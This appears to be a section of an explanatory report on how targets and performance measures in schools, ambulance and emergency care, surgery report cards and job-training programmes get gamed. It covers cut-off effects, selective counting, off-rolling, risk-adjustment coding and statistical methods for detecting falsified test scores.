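A stronger case for accountability is that pupils may also have learned more, even though some of the gains were inflated. Brian Jacob, the economist who had carried out the Chicago study, and fellow economist Thomas Dee examined the No Child Left Behind Act in their 2011 article *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. The law applied to every state at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared states that already had sanctions for schools, where the law changed less, with states that had none.

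"The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement" (Dee and Jacob, 2011) used scores from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, so coaching for a state's own test could not easily produce its results. It found that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. It also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among groups that had usually done badly, but no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

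In Texas, too, the clearest progress on NAEP was in fourth-grade mathematics. One likely reason is that children learn most of their mathematics at school, whereas reading depends more on their families. Schools therefore have more room to improve students' mathematics and, as the 1991 district study found, to inflate their scores.

In their 2016 article *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated schools partly on their pass rates and raised the required rates over time. A school could therefore risk a bad rating in one year but not in another, which let the researchers compare neighbouring year groups within the same school.

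Schools at risk of the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", raised their pupils' mathematics scores. Those pupils were later more likely to complete a four-year college degree, and at age 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. Coaching on question formats alone would probably not have such lasting effects.

Pressure to reach a higher rating, "Recognized", brought no overall benefit and harmed the lowest-scoring pupils, who later had much lower college attainment and earnings. Schools under this pressure also put more low-scoring pupils into special education categories that exempted them from the test. The same tests and ratings did help pupils in schools that were trying to avoid a lower rating.

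### State and national results since 2009

Texas attracted researchers because its gains looked extraordinary, so it may exaggerate the usual size of the problem. For a broader estimate, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024. They found that state tests showed an average of 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years. Earlier research found an average gap of 0.08 across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. Both figures are far below the 0.75 in Kentucky, although a gap of 0.05 every two years would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over a decade.

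The average gap does not measure how inflated any particular state's scores are. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, and less than half of the variation in its two-year changes reflects real differences in progress. A state whose own scores rise faster than its NAEP scores over two years may just have had an unlucky NAEP sample. Some of the average gap may also reflect differences in content between state tests and NAEP.

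State tests still contain useful information. After correcting for random error, Reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between changes in state test scores and changes in NAEP scores at 0.74 to 0.83. States that reported more progress on their own tests therefore usually made more progress on NAEP. In some cases, an estimate based on state scores was closer to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own noisy result.

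States can also raise their reported results by lowering the score that counts as "proficient". Suppose scores follow a bell curve and half of a state's pupils pass. If the state lowers the pass mark by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 60 per cent will pass, even if no one has learned more. Klein and colleagues compared average scores instead of pass rates partly to avoid this problem.

Ho and Polikoff (2025) write in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that American politicians have repeatedly announced unrealistic goals and then allowed more and more flexibility in meeting them. In the 1970s, for example, many states began to require pupils to pass a basic competency test before graduating, but they set low pass marks and allowed many retakes.

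A state may have good reasons to raise or lower its standards, such as a new curriculum, but any change makes pupils' progress harder to follow. Reardon and colleagues looked for changes in tests or pass marks across 204 combinations of state, subject and grade. Only 34 kept a comparable scale from 2013 to 2015, when many states were adopting new tests for the Common Core, a shared set of curriculum standards. From 2022 to 2024, 156 did, so nearly a quarter still had a break in their results. A new test also gives teachers new question formats to learn. Theories of score inflation therefore predict that state test scores will rise more than NAEP scores, particularly in a new test's early years.

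## Cut-offs and the cases near them

A cut-off is a line on an indicator at which the reward or penalty jumps. A pass mark, for example, affects how many pupils count as proficient and which pupils a school has most reason to help. An organisation benefits most from extra effort on cases it can move across the line, and may gain nothing from extra effort on the rest.

### Why a pass mark makes some pupils worth more

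Suppose a state judges a school of 100 pupils by the share who pass a test. Three pupils are on course to miss the pass mark by 2, 15 and 40 points, and each hour of extra tuition raises a pupil's score by half a point.

| Points below the pass mark | Hours needed to pass | Effect of 4 hours on the pass rate | Effect of 4 hours on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +1 percentage point | +0.02 points |
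| 15 | 30 | None | +0.02 points |
| 40 | 80 | None | +0.02 points |

All three pupils would learn the same amount from four hours of tuition, but only the first would improve the school's result. If the state judged the school on its average score instead, the school would have no reason to prefer any of them.

Teachers cannot predict scores exactly, so in practice they would compare how much tuition raises each pupil's chance of passing. If luck on the day shifts scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, four hours of tuition raises the first pupil's chance from about 34 to 50 per cent. The second pupil's chance rises from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and the third's stays close to zero. A pupil expected to pass by 2 points is also worth helping, because the same four hours raise that pupil's chance from about 66 to 79 per cent. Teachers who want only to raise the pass rate can ignore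 pupils far above the line as well as those far below it.

### Who gained in Chicago and Texas

Chicago introduced rules of this kind twice, through its own reforms in 1996 and under the No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The required standard differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near the standard at the time.

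Jacob's earlier finding that Chicago's lowest-scoring schools improved most is compatible with this. A low-scoring school still has some pupils close to the cut-off, and it can improve its results by raising their scores while its lowest-scoring pupils do not improve.

Texas used two sets of cut-offs in the 1990s, a pass mark for pupils and minimum pass rates that schools needed for each rating. One more pass therefore mattered much more to a school on the edge of a rating than to one in the middle. Reback (2008), in *Teaching to the rating*, used records that followed individual pupils to calculate how much each school could gain in the short run from improving each pupil's expected result. Pupils did better than expected when their scores mattered most to the school's rating.

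Reback also found that low-achieving pupils did better than expected in mathematics when many of their classmates' mathematics scores mattered to the rating, but relatively high-achieving pupils did not. Schools seem to have combined help for particular pupils with broader changes in teaching or resources, which can benefit weak pupils even when made for the sake of others.

A cut-off therefore doesn't always leave the weakest pupils behind, but it gives schools no reason to make sure those pupils benefit. Deming and colleagues found that pressure on Texas schools to earn a higher rating harmed their lowest-scoring pupils in the long run.

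When schools focus their teaching on pupils near the pass mark, those pupils may really learn more, so the concern is mainly about fairness to other pupils and the school's priorities. Staff who control the marking can instead raise scores directly, which takes less effort. In New York, exam scores bunched at the pass mark, and Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near it.

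### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

Time limits work like pass marks. The English ambulance target for category A (life-threatening) calls set the limit at eight minutes, although that point has no special medical significance. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, cite Scottish research on cardiac arrests that ambulance crews reached within 14 minutes. Only 6 per cent of those patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 per cent. Each minute saved helps, but the target recorded only whether the ambulance arrived within eight. Staff commonly thought that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

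The limit also made false records easier to detect. Response times depend on distance, traffic and the number of free ambulances, none of which changes abruptly at eight minutes. A graph of accurately recorded times should therefore slope down fairly smoothly, with nearly as many calls just after eight minutes as just before. If staff change 8:20 to 7:55, the graph will show too few calls just after eight minutes and too many just before. An excess of results just on the favourable side of a cut-off is called bunching.

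The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service at the time, reviewed one ambulance service and found that staff had "corrected" the times of late responses to under eight minutes. It then examined the data for every service in England. Where a graph of response times had a clear break at eight minutes, analysts used the number of responses that took between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict the number that took between 8:01 and 9:00, with a margin for chance. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside that margin. About a third of services had made such corrections.

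Some spikes have causes other than gaming. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. An analyst who looked only at the eight-minute mark would have mistaken poor record-keeping for gaming.

The size of the spike also limits how much of the improvement the corrections can explain. The Commission estimated that corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while some services had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. Wales had the same target but no published star ratings, and when its ambulance service missed the target, the government lowered the target from 75 to 65 and then 60 per cent. Neither Wales nor Scotland reached 60 per cent of these calls in time, while England averaged 75 per cent from 2003.

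The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, however, and the share of these that English services reached within eight minutes barely changed. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls in time. A second target, to reach 95 per cent of category A calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones, limited the wait for category A patients whom ambulances did not reach within eight minutes.

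A more serious weakness was the definition of category A. Some services put under 10 per cent of their calls in this category and others put in over 50 per cent, a gap that persisted from 2001 to 2005. Suppose a service reaches 24 of its 40 category A calls in time, or 60 per cent. If it moves eight of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 24 out of 32, which is exactly the target of 75 per cent. This creates no spike in response times just before eight minutes. If staff choose the category at the start, according to whether they expect to arrive in time, the graph may look ordinary.

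Staff at many services reported this, but the Commission found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers had come forward, a government audit found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's category afterwards to fit the response time. Detection did not reliably stop the older practice of altering times either. Wiltshire's service had been one of the worst offenders in the Commission's investigation, yet its control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

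### Four hours in the emergency department

England's four-hour standard requires emergency department staff to admit each patient to a ward, send them home or arrange a transfer to another hospital within four hours of arrival. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, according to National Audit Office figures that Bevan and Hood cite. The share fell while more people were using the departments, and patients became more satisfied.

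In 2004/05, official figures showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey reported doing so. The survey carried far less weight in the ratings than the official times, so it serves as a rough check on them. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to explain by memory alone.

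Departure times also bunched just before four hours, though less sharply than ambulance times did before eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, which protected the hospitals' figures but left the ambulance service with fewer vehicles to answer other emergency calls. Bevan and Hood cite a report of a death in connection with such delays. Hospitals also cancelled planned operations during the weeks when the government was measuring their performance.

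Bunching is harder to interpret here than for ambulances. A department can produce a spike by changing the recorded time, but also by doing what the target was meant to encourage, such as finding a doctor for a patient who has waited three and a half hours.

### Estimating the effect on deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to ask whether the four-hour limit had helped or harmed patients. They relied on the spike because the target covered all of England, which left no hospitals without it for comparison, and because there were no systematic waiting-time data from before 2004. They studied 24.7 million visits to emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. At the time, a hospital that failed to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what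 it earned from an average visit.

They first estimated how long patients would have stayed without the limit:

1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval.
2. They set aside the stretch from 180 to 400 minutes, where the limit seemed to affect departures, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest.
3. They extended the curve across the gap. The end of the gap, at 400 minutes, was the point at which the extra patients before four hours matched the missing patients after it.

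Comparing this curve with the actual departures, they estimated that the four-hour limit shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range of visit lengths. The estimated average was 59 minutes for patients who left within four hours but would have stayed longer without the limit.

Deaths were more difficult, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving them to the earlier side of the line raises the death rate there even if the limit does nobody any harm. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from this mixing alone:

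expected rate = ρ × D₁ + (1 − ρ) × D₂

Here ρ is the share of patients before the line who would have left by then anyway. D₁ is the death rate these patients would have had without the limit, and D₂ is the same rate for the patients who moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 80 per cent, D₁ is 2.5 per cent and D₂ is 4.5 per cent. The expected death rate before the line is then 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.9 per cent. If 2.5 per cent of all the patients before the line actually die, the limit has cut deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14 per cent. Someone who compared the actual rate with D₁ would see no change.

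Deaths within 30 days among the affected patients fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. For 2012/13, that means about 17,800 people survived at least 30 days because of the limit. After a year the reduction in deaths was about 3 per cent.

The estimate depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the limit did not affect patients who left within three hours, for example because doctors neglected them to attend to someone close to the limit. Gruber and colleagues found signs of such neglect only among new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours. The second is that doctors did not pick healthier patients to hurry through. The patients they hurried through were similar in age to those who stayed beyond four hours and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate understate the effect, if anything. Doctors also had little opportunity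 to choose, since a typical department had only three or four patients nearing the limit at once.

False records are an unlikely explanation. In honest data, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often as the last digit of the minutes. A check of these digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of visits. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, risking fines that a little more falsification would have avoided. This evidence covers later years, so it does not account for the survey gap of 2004/05.

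The limit distorted medical decisions. It raised the chance of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, but total treatment and time on the wards did not measurably increase. Many of the extra admissions were apparently placeholders that ended the recorded wait, and they helped to raise the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

These extra admissions don't seem to explain the fall in deaths. Waiting times and deaths fell most among the sickest groups of patients, but their admissions rose no more than those of other groups. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. Deaths fell most for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where prompt treatment matters, and deaths from cancer did not change significantly.

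A waiting-time target can distort behaviour and still help patients, because a shorter wait is valuable in itself. To get patients out in time, a department has to examine and test them sooner, which can save someone whose illness is not yet obvious. The same pressure leads to needless admissions when moving a patient to a ward is the quickest way to end the recorded wait. Rewriting an ambulance's arrival time does nothing for the patient. Taking the higher payments into account, Gruber and colleagues estimate that the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts only a year. This is slightly above the usual British benchmarks and well below the American ones.

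The study estimates the effect of removing the limit while staffing and computer systems stay the same, which is narrower than the effect of the whole policy since 2004. It would also miss any harm to patients waiting in ambulances, because the hospital started timing their wait only when they came in.

Other research supports the link between waiting and deaths. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes English research that found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours. Because that figure concerns long delays, it provides little evidence on whether the cut-off should be four hours or five.

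### The four-hour standard in 2026

The standard still formally requires 95 per cent, but hospitals last met it nationally in 2015, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, published in October 2025, set a lower target of 82 per cent for 2026/27, up from 78 per cent the year before. Performance in September 2025 was 75 per cent. The three-year plan also includes a goal of 85 per cent, which the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) criticised as still far short of the formal standard.

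NHS England had planned to replace the four-hour A&E standard with a new set of measures. The trade journal HSJ reported in *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review* that ministers had effectively abandoned that plan and wanted regulators to hold hospitals to the four-hour standard and to count waits of over 12 hours. The 12-hour count matters more when many patients wait longer than four hours, because the four-hour standard gives a hospital no further reason to hurry once a patient's wait has passed four hours.

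Recent progress has been modest. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced that a record number of patients had been dealt with within four hours. However, the target concerns the share of patients, and a record number can reflect record attendance. In the same month, the National Audit Office concluded that improvements in emergency departments had been smaller and slower than hoped. When NHS England publicised better hospital performance again in November, Lister (2026) objected in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand* that the improvement was very small and appeared only when the figures were viewed in certain ways.

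## Choosing who is counted

A school that wants a better average can leave its teaching alone and change which pupils the average includes. Suppose that 90 of its 100 pupils score 60 on average and the other 10 score 20. The school's average is (90 × 60 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 56. If the 10 weak pupils miss the test, the average becomes 60, although nobody has learned anything more. In general, when a share s of the cases leaves the calculation, the average rises by

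s / (1 − s) × (A − W)

where A is the old average and W is the average among those who left. Here that gives 0.1 / 0.9 × (56 − 20) = 4 points. Pass rates respond in the same way, just as an ambulance service's figures improve when staff move late calls out of category A.

Moving a case from one organisation to another can improve the average results of both. If a pupil who scores 50 moves from a school that averages 60 to one that averages 40, both schools' averages rise.

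Organisations can avoid taking on cases likely to worsen their results, which is called cream-skimming, or remove such cases they already have. Family doctors, for instance, can exclude patients from their targets, and hospitals can take patients off waiting lists. The harm varies a great deal, since a pupil exempt from a test may still get the same lessons, but a patient whom every surgeon refuses doesn't get the operation.

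### Exempting and suspending pupils

In the 1990s Texas left many pupils in special education out of its school ratings. It also required poorer pupils and each large ethnic group to reach the pass rate separately, so a school gained most by exempting weak pupils from whichever group was holding its rating down. In *Tinkering toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) compared exemption rates between groups, schools and years as these incentives changed. They found a moderate rise in exemptions where these would help the rating. Deming (2016) adds that schools could benefit by encouraging weak pupils to drop out.

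Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed the same Florida pupils before and after the state introduced a high-stakes test. Schools, especially low-income ones close to failing, became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled. Jacob found that after Chicago's 1996 reforms, schools placed more pupils in special education and held back more pupils before they reached the grades where the new promotion rules applied.

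Reclassification was concentrated in the schools with the most to gain from it. Some of the reclassified pupils may have needed the extra help, and a new test may have revealed their difficulties, but that would not easily explain why these schools reclassified more pupils.

Schools also seem to respond to what an exemption would cost them. In *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population*, Chakrabarti (2013) studied Florida schools that had received the lowest grade. These schools moved more pupils into an exempt category for those with limited English, but not into exempt special education categories. One likely reason is that pupils in special education could use a publicly funded voucher to attend a private school, and their original school would lose their funding.

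A school can also keep a pupil from taking the test by suspending them. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in Florida in which schools suspended two pupils who both had earlier test scores on record. He compared the suspensions within each incident, which helps control for the seriousness of the offence. Schools gave low-scoring pupils longer suspensions than high-scoring ones throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the test, and only in grades that took it. If low-scoring pupils tended to play a worse part in these incidents, that could explain the year-round gap, but it's hard to see why it would widen the gap around the test only in tested grades.

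### Off-rolling in England

England judges secondary schools largely by the exams pupils take at the end of year 11, when they are about 16. According to the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data* (2026), a state school's 2026 results cover the pupils who were on its roll in year 11 on 15 January. A pupil who leaves on 14 January does not count towards the school's results, even after more than four years there.

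Schools can gain from "off-rolling". Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed, but warnings over 'gaps in data'* defines this as removing a pupil from the roll without a permanent exclusion, mainly in the school's interests. The pupil may go to another school, to home education or to no school at all.

*Off-rolling* (2019), an analysis by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, found that over 20,000 pupils left a state secondary school between January of year 10 and January of year 11 in 2017–18. About half did not reappear at another state school. A statistical model that compared schools with similar pupils identified around 340 with exceptional losses. These were 11 per cent of secondary schools but accounted for 22 per cent of the leavers.

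The 340 schools were not necessarily off-rolling, because families move house and some pupils transfer to specialist schools. Ofsted inspected around 100 schools with high pupil movement between September 2018 and June 2019, and only five inspection reports from that period mentioned off-rolling directly. An inspector can see that a pupil has left for home education but may struggle to find out who suggested it.

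Other evidence makes it unlikely that all the moves were innocent. In a survey of more than 1,000 teachers commissioned by Ofsted, only a third of those with experience of off-rolling believed that the pupils went on to other mainstream schools, and only a fifth said that anyone checked what had happened to them. Tes' *Off-rolling* reports an estimate by the Education Policy Institute, a think tank, that more than 60,000 pupils in one year 11 group had left a secondary school without explanation in the previous five years. The institute could not tell how many of those moves were in the pupil's interests.

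FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two* (2019) gives a narrower estimate. It puts the number of pupils in a single year group who were still in England, but had either taken no qualifications or taken some that did not count in any school's results, at 6,700 to 9,200.

If schools were responding to the measure, fewer pupils should have left when results had no consequences. The pandemic provided a rough test, because the government did not use results from 2020 and 2021 to judge schools. Schools Week's *Ofsted annual report 2021-22* reports that Ofsted found 160 schools with exceptional pupil movement between January 2020 and January 2021, down from 320 in the previous analysis. Ofsted suggested that schools may have had less incentive to off-roll. But the pandemic also disrupted almost everything else about schooling, so the drop is weak evidence that schools had been responding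 to the measure.

FFT Education Datalab followed the 609,000 pupils who were in year 7 in January 2020. By the end of year 11, 15 per cent had left their original school, and the researchers could find no destination for 24,000. Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to change schools or leave the mainstream state sector. At 24 schools, the year group shrank by more than a quarter, though some of these schools are near specialist schools that admit pupils at 14.

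No official figure separates off-rolling from other moves. Ofsted's annual report for 2024/25 says the number of children in home education rose by 21 per cent in a year and the number missing education entirely rose by 19 per cent, but these totals include children of all ages who left for many different reasons. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs* (2025), the minister Olivia Bailey said the education department held no data on pupils off-rolled while waiting for a special needs assessment.

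The Department for Education's schools white paper, *Every Child Achieving and Thriving* (2026), promises closer scrutiny through an internal dashboard of suspicious patterns and an annual review of pupil moves. However, Schools Week points out that schools do not have to report why a pupil left unless they permanently excluded the pupil, and that there is no national record of "managed moves" between schools. The dashboard may therefore show officials where to ask questions, but it won't give them the reasons for these moves.

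One proposal for changing the counting rule would hold schools accountable for the results of pupils they formally exclude. FFT Education Datalab objected that this would give head teachers a stronger reason to remove pupils informally. According to Schools Week's *FFT Education Datalab: almost 8,000 pupils disappeared from schools last year*, the researchers preferred to divide each pupil's results among schools in proportion to the time the pupil spent at each. A school that taught a pupil for three of the five years would keep three-fifths of the result, good or bad. Schools could still improve their results by off-rolling pupils, but the gain would be smaller, and smallest just before the exams.

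### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. The published rates were meant to help patients choose better hospitals and to encourage weak hospitals to improve. But surgeons could also protect their figures by refusing patients who were likely to die.

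Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared older patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They studied people who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons had not selected this group. They measured how ill each patient was by hospital spending in the year before, which surgeons could not alter by filling in a form differently.

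After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, their bypass patients became healthier relative to those in other states, while their heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses overall, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. Patients within each hospital also became more alike, which suggests that sicker patients were going to hospitals better able to treat them. On balance, care cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients, even though this sorting should have helped. Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years and limit their conclusion to the short run.

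When Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports*, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Other researchers have found little sign of avoidance. Peterson and colleagues (1998) checked whether more of New York's older bypass patients were having to leave the state for surgery. The share who left fell slightly between 1987 and 1992, and deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 per cent, compared with 19 per cent nationally. Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) examined 25,730 bypass operations over eight years in north-west England and found that deaths declined after results were published, while surgeons took on patients with higher recorded risks.

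Recorded risk is doubtful evidence of whether surgeons avoid high-risk patients, since surgeons' own teams record it. Vallance and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in a study of bowel cancer surgery in England by starting with everyone who had a diagnosis. The share who had planned major surgery was about 39 per cent before England published surgeons' results and 40 per cent afterwards. Deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent. This is good evidence against widespread avoidance, but it comes from a different operation and health system. Surgery is often the only hope of a cure for bowel cancer, whereas many heart patients can have drugs or a less invasive procedure, so a surgeon can more easily decline to operate on them.

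### What risk adjustment can and cannot do

Risk adjustment compares each organisation's results with the results that an average organisation would get from the same cases. Analysts use past records to estimate how age, other illnesses and similar factors affect the chance of death, then add up the estimated chances for a surgeon's patients. New York calculates

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

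A surgeon with 10 deaths where the formula predicts 10 gets the same risk-adjusted rate as a colleague with 2 deaths where it predicts 2. Surgeons who take harder cases no longer look worse for it, if the formula includes whatever makes those cases harder.

Suppose a surgeon has had 2 deaths against an expected 2, in a state where the average death rate is 2.5 per cent. The surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate is then also 2.5 per cent. The formula gives a new patient a 5 per cent risk of death, but the surgeon can see that the patient is frail, which the form does not record, and puts the risk at 15 per cent. If the patient survives, the surgeon's rate falls to 2.4 per cent. If the patient dies, it rises to 3.7 per cent. At a 15 per cent risk, operating would on average worsen the rate, so refusing is safer for the surgeon. Refusal may be worse for the patient, who might have a 40 per cent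 chance of dying without the operation, but the rating does not count deaths among patients the surgeon turned away.

Even a perfect formula would leave some of this incentive. If the true risk were 5 per cent, accepting the patient would make no difference to the surgeon's rate on average, but one death would still raise that rate to 3.7. A surgeon who fears a bad year more than they value a good one would therefore prefer easy cases. Averaging over several years reduces this problem but makes the ratings slower to reflect a change in quality.

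Risk adjustment also gives hospitals a reason to make patients look sicker on paper. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent between 1989 and 1991, and the share with kidney failure from 0.4 to 2.8 per cent. Patients are unlikely to have changed so much in two years. Some hospitals may just have started filling in the forms properly, but fuller records lower the adjusted death rate whatever the motive. Severity coding raises the same difficulty under the US readmission penalty.

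The effect on New York's headline result may have been large. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the state's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent. The unadjusted rate fell by only about a fifth, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The rest of the improvement was real only if patients became as much sicker as the records implied.

### Job training in the United States

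In employment programmes, the people most likely to find work are often those who would have found it anyway. Suppose training raises one applicant's chance of a job from 80 to 85 per cent and another's from 20 to 40. The second gains four times as much, but a programme whose bonus depends on how many trainees find work does better by enrolling the first. Adjusting for each person's starting chances would remove that advantage, if officials could estimate those chances well.

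The US Job Training Partnership Act, which took effect in 1983, gave local agencies extra money for meeting standards such as the share of trainees in work when they left the programme. Far more people were eligible than the agencies could train, so staff had a lot of choice over whom to enrol. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to training or to a control group. This let them compare the short-term results that earned bonuses with the effect of training on later employment and earnings. The relationship was weak and sometimes negative.

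Yet they estimated that cream-skimming did little to change the programme's total benefit. Short-term results predicted so poorly who would gain that choosing people likely to do well on them was not much better or worse than choosing in some other way. Cream-skimming could still be unfair to those who lost a place. However, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, found that caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to favour less employable applicants despite the standards.

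Agencies also controlled when a trainee counted. Employment was measured on the date the agency formally ended a trainee's enrolment, which could be up to 90 days after training finished. Suppose that 58 of 100 trainees have jobs and the standard is 60 per cent. If the agency keeps 10 of the jobless trainees enrolled until the next year, it reports 58 out of 90, or 64 per cent. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed these dates to increase their awards. An agency ended enrolment promptly for trainees with jobs and kept the others enrolled in case they found work. It then ended enrolment for those still jobless in batches at the end of the accounting year, when this would reduce its award least. Courty and Marschke also found that this behaviour reduced the benefit of the training itself.

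### Britain's Work Programme

When the government launched the Work Programme in 2011, it set prices meant to prevent cream-skimming. Private and charitable contractors earned most of their money when a long-term unemployed person stayed in work for several months. The government paid them up to about £3,800 for a young jobseeker and up to about £13,700 for some people who had been on sickness benefits. Jobcentres also assigned people at random among the contractors in each area, so a contractor could not turn anyone away.

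After people arrived, contractors could still decide how much help to give each of them. Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, found that staff commonly concentrated on people who seemed close to getting a job and "parked" the others, giving them very little help. The payment groups depended mainly on which benefit a person received, and people on the same benefit differed widely. A contractor earned the same fee for a recently qualified electrician with a mild back problem as for someone with a severe illness who had not worked in a decade.

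The higher prices were also too low to make the hardest cases profitable. In 2014 the National Audit Office reported that contractors expected to spend less than half what they had planned in their bids on each person in the harder-to-help groups. Tight budgets may explain some of that cut, because the programme as a whole was placing fewer people than contractors had forecast. But a contractor that is short of money also has more reason to spend it on the people most likely to earn it a fee.

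## Falsified test scores and what stopped them

Exempting the weakest pupils from a test leaves the other pupils' scores accurate, but staff can also falsify scores. They try to hide it, so researchers have to infer it from patterns in the data. The most detailed work comes from Chicago, where the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had every pupil's answer to every question.

### How to find altered answer sheets

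Chicago's schools received the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, a week or two before pupils sat it. Afterwards, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an easy opportunity to change answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used results from grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000 to look for classrooms that were unusual in two ways.

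One is a large gain followed by a fall. If a teacher alters answers, the pupils' scores jump but their knowledge does not, so the gain should disappear the next year unless their new teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. They then calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

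A class that ranks 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next gets 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. If a good teacher raises a class to the same 0.98 and the pupils then make ordinary progress, ranking 0.50 the next year, the class gets 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

The other is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's other test scores and background to estimate how likely that pupil was to choose each answer to each question. They then measured four signs:

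- **Identical blocks.** They searched each class for the run of identical answers that was least likely to have arisen by chance. In one class, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end, where the questions are hard.
- **Correlated answers.** Pupils in a class may agree more than expected across the whole test. This can expose a teacher who was careful not to alter long runs.
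- **Correlation concentrated in a few questions.** Pupils who share a teacher may agree for innocent reasons. It is more suspicious if they agree very strongly on some questions and no more than usual on the rest.
- **Easy questions wrong and hard ones right.** They compared pupils with others in the city who had the same total score on the same test.

They ranked the classes on each sign, squared the ranks and added them up. Squaring gives more weight to the most extreme results.

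Some honest classes will be extreme on both measures by luck. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 honest classes have extreme changes in scores, 5 per cent have extreme answer patterns, and the two are unrelated. Chance would then put 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 classes in both groups. If 14 classes are in both, cheating probably accounts for about 11.5 of them. Each of the 14 has roughly a four in five chance of being a cheating class, so the method is better at estimating how common cheating is than at proving who cheated. Jacob and Levitt estimated the chance overlap from classes with less suspicious results, few of which were likely to involve cheating.

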